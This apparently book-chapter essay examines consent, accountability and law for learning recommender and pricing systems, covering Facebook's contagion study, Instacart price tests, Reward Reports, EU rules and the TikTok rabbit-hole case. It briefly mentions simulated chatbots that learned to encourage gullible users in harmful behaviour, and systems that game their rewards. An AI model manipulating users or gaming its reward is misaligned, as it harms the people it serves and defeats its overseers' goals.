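The best-known dispute about consent online concerns a Facebook experiment that did not use a learning system. For a week in January 2012, Facebook left some emotional posts out of the feeds of 689,003 people, showing some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* that people who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote.

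According to the paper, users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. They had not given informed consent by the standard Dinklo and colleagues describe, because nobody had told them about the experiment and they could not decline it. After public protests, the journal published an expression of concern that the study may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

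The experiment had a tiny effect, and Facebook was already deciding which posts people saw. If it had permanently made the same change to everyone's feed without measuring anything, probably nobody would have mentioned consent. But the researchers did not know beforehand that the effect would be tiny, and some of the 689,003 people in the experiment may have been depressed.

### Instacart's price tests

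Instacart is an American company that delivers groceries from other companies' shops. In September 2025, researchers had 437 volunteers put the same groceries in their Instacart baskets at the same time. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), based on 193 usable sets of the volunteers' screenshots, reports that 74% of the items had more than one price. For these items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. At one shop in Seattle, a box of crackers was priced at $3.99 for 8% of the volunteers and $4.89 for 62%.

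The total for a basket varied by about 7%, which the report converts into $1,200 a year for a household of four. That is the difference between always paying the highest total and always paying the lowest. If Instacart reassigned shoppers at random from time to time, few households would have paid the highest total all year.

Instacart used software called Eversight, which it had bought in 2022, but it is unclear whether the software learned from sales while the price tests were running. Instacart's *Empowering world class brands and retailers* advertises price experiments that the software designs, runs and evaluates automatically. *Adaptive experimentation and optimization in automated promotional testing* (Moran and Montero, 2019), a patent held by Eversight, describes testing promotions in repeated rounds. According to VentureBeat's *Eversight uses AI to optimize pricing in brick and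 mortar stores*, the software suggested making a new price permanent in physical shops if the item sold better. Instacart has also described using contextual bandits, but not in connection with the price tests.

None of this shows that the more profitable prices became more common during a test. Instacart denies that this was dynamic pricing and says that the prices did not depend on personal data or individual shopping behaviour. Groundwork Collaborative likewise found no meaningful link between the prices people saw and their age, race, gender or income. The public evidence therefore suggests an automated experiment with random assignment, but does not clearly show reinforcement learning.

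The shoppers could not have consented in either case. Instacart told retailers on its product page that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." A shopper who saw crackers for $4.89 had no way to know that someone else saw $3.99. Quartz reports that Instacart had offered these tests to retailers since 2023, so they may have run for about two years before the volunteers compared prices. Instacart ended them on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the report came out, according to Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

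### Is it better not to test?

The best defence of experiments without consent is that the alternative is often also an experiment, but one that teaches nobody anything. If a clinic manager likes the blunt reminder and sends it to everyone, the patients haven't consented to that either. If it works badly, all of them suffer, and the clinic may never find out. Testing two reminders exposes only half the patients to the worse one, and only until the clinic knows which it is.

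Many people nevertheless prefer the manager's guess. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Each participant read one version, in which the director printed the precautions on the doctors' badges, put them on posters, or randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better. People found the experiment less appropriate than either policy alone, possibly because they assumed the director should already know which was better.

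Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) replied in *The minimum mean paradox* that such results don't prove people dislike experiments. Suppose half the participants rate badges 5 and posters 3, and the other half do the opposite. Each policy then averages 4. If everyone rates the experiment as low as the policy they like less, because some patients will get that policy, the experiment averages 3 even though nobody dislikes experiments as such.

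Heck and colleagues (2020) then had the same people rate the two policies and the experiment. Many still rated the experiment below the policy they liked less, so the paradox can explain at most part of the original result.

Even if people's dislike of experiments is irrational, that doesn't by itself justify ignoring consent. The argument for experimenting without consent is strongest when the experimenter wants what the participants want, as with a hospital trying to prevent infections. Instacart's tests helped retailers learn how much shoppers would pay, which most shoppers wouldn't want to help with. The argument also assumes that the test ends and people then get the better option, but a system that never stops exploring will always give some people an option that looks worse.

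### What each remedy lets people refuse

Requiring full consent for every recommendation would be unworkable, but there are several other ways to give people some say.

| Remedy | What people can refuse | What they can't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Consent at enrolment | The whole study | Later changes in treatment, unless they leave |
| Notice with a way out | Staying in, if they see the notice | Whatever happened before they saw it |
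| Exploration on volunteers only | Being experimented on, while keeping the service | The policy learned from the volunteers |
| Oversight board | Nothing themselves | Anything the board allows |
| User controls | Some kinds of content | The experiment |

Asking for consent at enrolment suits trials in which a bad choice by the system could do serious harm and there is time to explain. Notifying people and letting them opt out is easier, and probably enough for systems that send text messages. The DIAMANTE trial did both. Most people don't read notices, though, so a company can notify people and offer an opt-out while hardly anyone knows about the experiment.

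Exploring only on volunteers comes closest to giving people the right to refuse that they have in ordinary research, but finding volunteers is difficult. Raghavan and colleagues note that when people can ignore a recommendation, a system that explores has to give them some incentive to try it for the sake of later users. A service could offer volunteers a discount, but this would appeal most to people with little money and could add to the uneven burden described earlier.

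An oversight board can protect people who never read notices and consider risks that no single user would spot. Although it can't approve each of a learning system's choices in advance, it can approve the list of possible actions, cap the share of random choices and decide when exploration must stop, as the Boston trial's limit of four deaths did.

It is less clear how a board should weigh the benefits against people's wishes. Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, propose that teams choose the test with the highest value of

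information gained − ethical harm − cost

where each term is a forecast. Gupta and colleagues give privacy and fairness as examples of ethical values but not consent, and even if consent were added, a sufficiently informative test could outweigh a great many refusals. A board that takes consent seriously would have to rule out some tests however much they might teach.

### Telling Facebook what you want

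User controls have improved recently. On 13 October, Bell (2026) reported in *Don't like your Facebook feed?* that Meta was asking Facebook users what they would rather see. People can now describe their interests or complaints in their own words, and Meta says recommendations can change within the same session. Meta's *User Control* lists older options, including hiding suggested posts that contain certain words and pausing suggested posts for 30 days.

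These controls are useful, but using them is not consent to experiments. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, points out that Meta combines users' written instructions with its existing signals. If someone asks for no more posts about an illness and then reads one, it is unclear whether the request or the reading counts for more. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, the system's models and the data they use also change frequently as it learns, so an instruction that worked in October may work differently in December.

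Trattner would like an explicit request to stay in force for a stated time unless the user changes it, and suggests testing whether excluded topics reappear before that time is up. This would let users actually refuse a topic, but only a topic. Someone who has excluded disaster videos could still be shown a video chosen at random from the rest, and the system would still learn from how they responded.

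### How opting out can mislead the system

When people can refuse more freely, those who still take part may be less like everyone else. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 700 are easy-going and 300 are wary. A polite reminder works for 50% of each group. A blunt one works for 60% of the easy-going patients but only 20% of the wary ones. Overall, the blunt reminder works for 48% of patients, so the polite one is slightly better.

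Now suppose the clinic tests the reminders only on volunteers, and 80% of the easy-going patients agree but only 20% of the wary ones. That gives 560 easy-going volunteers and 60 wary ones. The blunt reminder works for about 56% of these volunteers, so it looks clearly better than the polite one. If the clinic then sends the blunt reminder to everyone, 70 more easy-going patients turn up than with the polite one, but 90 fewer wary patients do, so the harm falls on the group more likely to have refused to take part.

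If the clinic has recorded who is wary, it can correct for this by counting each wary volunteer five times and each easy-going one 1.25 times. But only about 30 wary volunteers would get each reminder, so the corrected result would depend heavily on chance. Without that record, the clinic can't make the correction, but it could still limit the harm by using what it learned only for the volunteers and continuing to send everyone else the polite reminder.

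The distortion can be worse when people opt out after seeing what they were assigned. If Instacart had told shoppers about the tests and let them switch to the lowest price, nearly everyone who saw a higher one would have switched, and the retailer would have learned almost nothing about how many people would pay $4.89.

Wilson and colleagues argue that people who agree to join a security study may differ from other users, and that people may behave differently if they know they are in one. Both concerns are reasonable, but companies can use them as an excuse not to ask for consent. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested either concern rigorously, and they call for a study.

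Such a study would be hard to do without experimenting on people who had not agreed. The clinic could compare how volunteers and refusers respond to the reminder it already uses, without experimenting on the refusers. But in the example, the polite reminder works for 50% of both groups, so the comparison would show no difference and the clinic would choose the wrong reminder.

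## Who is answerable, and under what law?

A clinic that can't tell patients in advance which reminders its system will send may also struggle to explain later why it treated one of them as it did. An inspector can test a fixed policy once and certify it, but if the policy learns every night, the certificate is out of date the next morning. Nightly updates also make complaints harder to investigate. Suppose a lender's system refuses someone in March and the person complains in June. By then the system has changed about 90 times, and if the lender didn't keep the March version, nobody can check what it would have decided on different facts.

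### What the lender would have to record

Suppose the system explores, so chance plays a part in its decisions. It gives one applicant a 19% chance of a loan, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and approves the loan if the number is below 0.19. The number is 0.55, so it refuses. The applicant later discovers that the system used the wrong income. To find out whether the error changed the decision, the lender has to run the March version again with the right income. If the applicant's chance is then 80%, the same random number would have led to a loan. If it is 30%, the error made a loan less likely but did not change the decision.

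To make this check possible, the lender has to keep several things for every decision:

- the facts the system received about the applicant, including any errors
- the version of the policy, in a form that someone can run again
- the actions the system could choose from, and any rules that had removed others
- the probability of each action, and the random number that settled the choice
- the reward in use at the time
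- any change that staff made to the decision

These records also help the lender identify the kind of complaint. The facts may be wrong, the policy may underrate people like the applicant, or the refusal may just have come from a random draw. In the last case, a letter that gives "income" as the main reason would be misleading.

Keeping old versions of a small bandit takes almost no storage. A clinic that uses Thompson sampling to choose between two reminders only has to save four counts. Keeping old versions is much harder for a network that chooses among millions of videos, and YouTube had not recorded the probabilities with which its older recommenders chose videos. A log that lets someone replay a decision is also a detailed file on a person, and European privacy law forbids organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need it.

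### Reward Reports

A log can explain a single decision, but not why the lender rewards its system for profit or who approved that. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document for this purpose. Developers already publish "model cards", which describe a trained model, and "datasheets", which describe a dataset. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) presents Reward Reports as a third kind of document, about what the system optimises. A Reward Report has six sections:

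1. *System details:* who runs the system, how long the reward will stay in use and whom to contact.
2. *Optimisation intent:* the goal, the measures that make up the reward, the measures that the organisation monitors but leaves out of it, and known ways in which such systems have gamed their rewards.
3. *Institutional interface:* whom the system affects, and whether they can contest its decisions.
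4. *Implementation:* how the designers built the reward, where the data come from and how often the system retrains.
5. *Evaluation:* the results of tests, and how much they reveal about real use.
6. *Maintenance:* when the organisation will review the document, which events require an earlier review, and a changelog.

Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference between these reports and other kinds of documentation. A clinic might state in its report that the reward is attendance, and that staff monitor opt-outs separately and will review the system if more than 2% of patients opt out. The clinic might then record in the changelog that opt-outs passed 2% in May and that it responded by adding a penalty for opt-outs to the reward.

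Designers also have to consider three kinds of feedback. *Control feedback* is the system's response to what it observes, such as texting a patient who has missed an appointment. *Behaviour feedback* is learning, such as sending a reminder more often because it works. *Exogenous feedback* is a change the system causes in the world around it, such as when patients get so many reminders that they start ignoring messages from every clinic. Gilbert and colleagues think designers can never include all such changes in the reward, so they want designers to keep updating the document.

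There is little sign that companies use Reward Reports. The published examples are by Gilbert and colleagues and cover a Meta chatbot called BlenderBot 3, a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic control project. For BlenderBot 3, they consulted the chatbot's designers and raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain it and what outputs would make Meta take it offline. They also invite others to contribute reports to a public collection. No large platform appears to publish one for its feed, and none of the laws discussed below requires it. Companies also have a reason not to write one, because an honest list of known failures would help anyone suing them. A regulator could reduce that risk by asking to see the reports in confidence.

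### Who has to comply in Europe

The European Union has the most detailed rules on such systems. These rules place duties on organisations, so a company can't escape them by saying that its system taught itself.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Organisations that decide why and how to use personal data | May 2018 |
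| Digital Services Act, Articles 34, 35 and 38 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | August 2023 for the first group |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms, except small companies | February 2024, earlier for the largest |
| AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation | Suppliers of a system and organisations that use it | February 2025 |
| AI Act, consent to real-world testing | Suppliers of certain high-risk systems | August 2026 |
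| AI Act, other high-risk duties | Suppliers and organisations that use the system, with separate duties | August 2026 in the original law |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk requirements. Under the proposal, they would apply to uses such as hiring and lending by December 2027 at the latest. When lenders must comply therefore depends on that amendment.

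### Contesting a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

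This covers many lenders and employers but few of the other systems described so far. An appointment reminder is not serious enough to qualify, and a recommended video usually is not either. The article also does not apply if a human really makes the decision and the system only advises. The EU's Court of Justice limited that exception in the SCHUFA case (2023), holding that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

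*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman whom a phone company had refused a contract. The court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It may be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result, but a complicated formula is not enough. For a learning system, working out how the result would have changed means rerunning the version that made the decision with different data. The lender therefore has a strong reason to keep the March version, although the GDPR does not expressly require it.

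### Approving a system that keeps changing

The AI Act classifies systems for choosing job applicants and assessing creditworthiness as high-risk, along with some used in education, public benefits and border control. The European Parliament wanted to include the recommenders of the largest social media platforms, but the final law left them out.

A supplier has to assess a high-risk system before putting it on the market, and again after any "substantial modification". A system that learns every night could therefore need a new assessment every day, so the Act lets the supplier describe in advance how the system may change. Changes that fit the description don't count as substantial modifications. For example, a supplier could specify that the approval threshold may move within a certain range but that the system will never use new kinds of facts about applicants. A vague description offers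 little protection, because "the system adjusts its policy to improve repayment" would allow almost any change. For hiring and lending systems, the supplier both writes the description and carries out the assessment.

Under the Act, suppliers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. An example is the bank that stopped lending to a group after five unlucky loans and so never got the data that would have corrected its mistake. The Act does not specify how to reduce this risk, or whether the bank should make some exploratory loans.

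High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and their suppliers and the organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. The logs are meant mainly for monitoring and finding risks. The Act doesn't expressly require anyone to record the probability of each action or save every version of the policy. It gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain high-risk decisions, but someone who was refused a loan in March and complains in October may find that the log no longer exists.

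The AI Act comes closest to research ethics in its rules on real-world testing. Before a supplier tests certain high-risk systems on people outside a laboratory, it needs approval from a public authority and informed consent from the participants, who can withdraw at any time. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible.

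But the Act defines such testing as temporary, and these rules cover testing before a system goes on the market. They don't clearly cover a system already on the market that keeps exploring for as long as it runs. They also don't apply to ordinary feeds or price tests like Instacart's, because neither is on the high-risk list.

### When influence becomes illegal

The AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban can apply because a system has this effect, even if nobody intended it. In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques without its supplier wanting it to, which is the usual worry about reinforcement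 learning.

A violation would be difficult to prove because someone has to show what a person would have decided without the manipulation, which nobody can observe for one individual. Experiments can show the effect on groups, as the field experiments on X did for political attitudes, but a slight change in how warmly people feel towards a party falls well short of significant harm.

A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It would not automatically cover the simulated chatbots that learned to encourage gullible users in harmful behaviour, because gullibility is not on the list, though the general ban might.

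### What platforms have to tell users

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a platform's terms and conditions to state the main criteria its recommender uses, why they matter, and how users can change them. Terms that change once a year can't describe the recommender's policy if it changes every day, but they could describe the reward. For example, "we recommend the videos we expect you to watch longest" would stay true through thousands of updates. A platform could also try to comply by listing inputs such as viewing history and location, but users would learn very little from that about what the system is built to increase.

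Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's interests, behaviour or other characteristics. A chronological feed would qualify. A plain bandit that learned which videos get the most clicks across all users probably would too, since it needs no facts about the individual user. Someone who turns off personalisation could therefore still be shown videos as part of a system's trial and error, and Article 38 doesn't prevent the platform from learning from that person's clicks.

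Articles 34 and 35 go further by requiring the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks from the design of their recommenders. Platforms have to do this at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They then have to reduce the risks, for instance by testing and changing the algorithms. Constant updates are less of a problem for these duties, because they concern the system's design and effects rather than one version of its policy.

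### The case against TikTok

The European Commission is now using these two articles against TikTok. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026), it criticised features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*, the Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll, introduce effective screen time breaks and adapt the recommender. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Gizmodo, *EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*).

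On 6 November, the Commission issued further preliminary findings on TikTok, this time about the "rabbit hole effect" (press release IP/26/2361). Its summary, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, explains that the more users interact with one type of content, the more similar content they get. This can be harmful if the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) connects the preliminary finding that TikTok had not assessed the risk adequately to Article 34, and the finding that it had not done enough to reduce the risk to Article 35.

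Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials examined some 20,000 videos and consulted specialists in mental health and in the design of such systems. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because they were concerned about the effect of seeing hundreds of similar ones. TikTok has a "not interested" button, but officials said it stops working after a while. They had obtained internal documents and data but said they didn't need the exact algorithm. They are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the evidence.

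The Commission wants TikTok to change what its recommendation system learns from. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that TikTok should give more weight to what users explicitly say they want and stop relying on viewing time to recommend videos. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), which quotes the press release at length, adds that TikTok should test the algorithm regularly.

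The Commission's definition of relying on viewing time matters because a recommender can use viewing time either as a fact about the user ("this person watches diet videos to the end") or as the reward. If TikTok removed it only from the facts, the system could still learn to show whatever keeps most people watching. Removing it only from the reward would still let the system use it to predict who is likely to click on diet videos.

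Explicit preferences also have drawbacks. Users rarely state them, as Kuaishou's questionnaire showed, and someone with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more weight-loss videos. The Commission's proposal would give users more control, but it would not stop them from choosing a feed that keeps showing them harmful content.

TikTok said the November findings are "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresent its platform and its commitment to safety. It can examine the Commission's file and reply before a final decision. If the Commission confirms a violation, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

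Martin also mentions an earlier case that shows why platforms should record which version of a feed each user gets. A 16-year-old took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Bloomberg reported that an internal TikTok review found he was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom the company withheld changes meant to reduce repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Without a record of the groups, nobody could have known that he hadn't received the changes, though this doesn't show that they would have saved him.

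Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that reform needs binding design rules rather than quick fixes to one platform. The Commission has proposed one such rule in its KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. The word "solely" may weaken the rule considerably, because a reward based 99% on watch time and 1% on questionnaire answers might comply.

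### The Los Angeles verdict

American law has no close equivalent to these duties, but people can sue for harm. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. In June the judge refused to order a new trial, and in July both companies appealed. TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, had settled before the trial.

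Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so the woman's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay. The verdict did not depend on whether a system had learned to manipulate her. It is less clear how this approach would work against a learned policy, because a recommender that chooses harmful posts is partly a design feature and partly a way of presenting other people's content.

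Six million dollars is very little for either company, but there are thousands of similar lawsuits. If 1,000 plaintiffs each won the same amount, the total would be $6 billion, which would give companies a strong reason to change their designs. However, a lawsuit can only begin after someone has been harmed.

### Australia's right to opt out

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, according to *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026). When the Act takes effect, users will be able to opt out of algorithmic feeds, and platforms will have to produce a written risk assessment every year and report major design changes that create new harms.

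The opt-out in the September draft would require platforms to send new and existing users a notification asking whether they want personalised recommendations in their default feed (Prime Minister of Australia, *My feed, My Way*, 2026). *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that most experts would have preferred a feed without recommendations unless users asked for them. The difference could be large, because many people will dismiss the notification without reading it.

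The draft of Australia's online safety law had fines of up to A$109 million. Under the final law, fines could reach billions of dollars, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that Australians will also get new powers to seek damages.

An opt-out lets people refuse a feed, but it may come too late to undo the feed's influence, as the experiment with chronological feeds on X suggests.

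### Can a complaint change what the system learns?

Article 22, opt-outs and the Los Angeles verdict concern a system's results, but they let it keep learning the same thing from other people. The rules on risk assessment and feedback loops affect the learning process. They can prevent harm to people who would never complain, but regulators have to find out how a system learns, or at least test it as thoroughly as the Commission says it tested TikTok.

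A right to contest decisions can also improve a system's learning if the organisation uses the results. Suppose only two of the bank's five borrowers from one group repaid. That 40% rate is below the bank's 60% threshold, so its system stopped lending to the group, even though the group's true repayment rate is 70%. Twenty applicants from the group then contest their refusals, and human reviewers approve them all. If 14 of them repay, the group's recorded rate rises to 16 out of 25, or 64%, and the system starts lending to the group again.

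The reviewers have in effect done the exploration that the system did not. People who complain may be more reliable borrowers than those who don't, so the new record could overstate how reliably the group repays. But Article 22 doesn't require the bank to add these loans to its data. If the bank treats each successful complaint as an exception and leaves it out, the system will refuse the next applicant from the group for the same reason.
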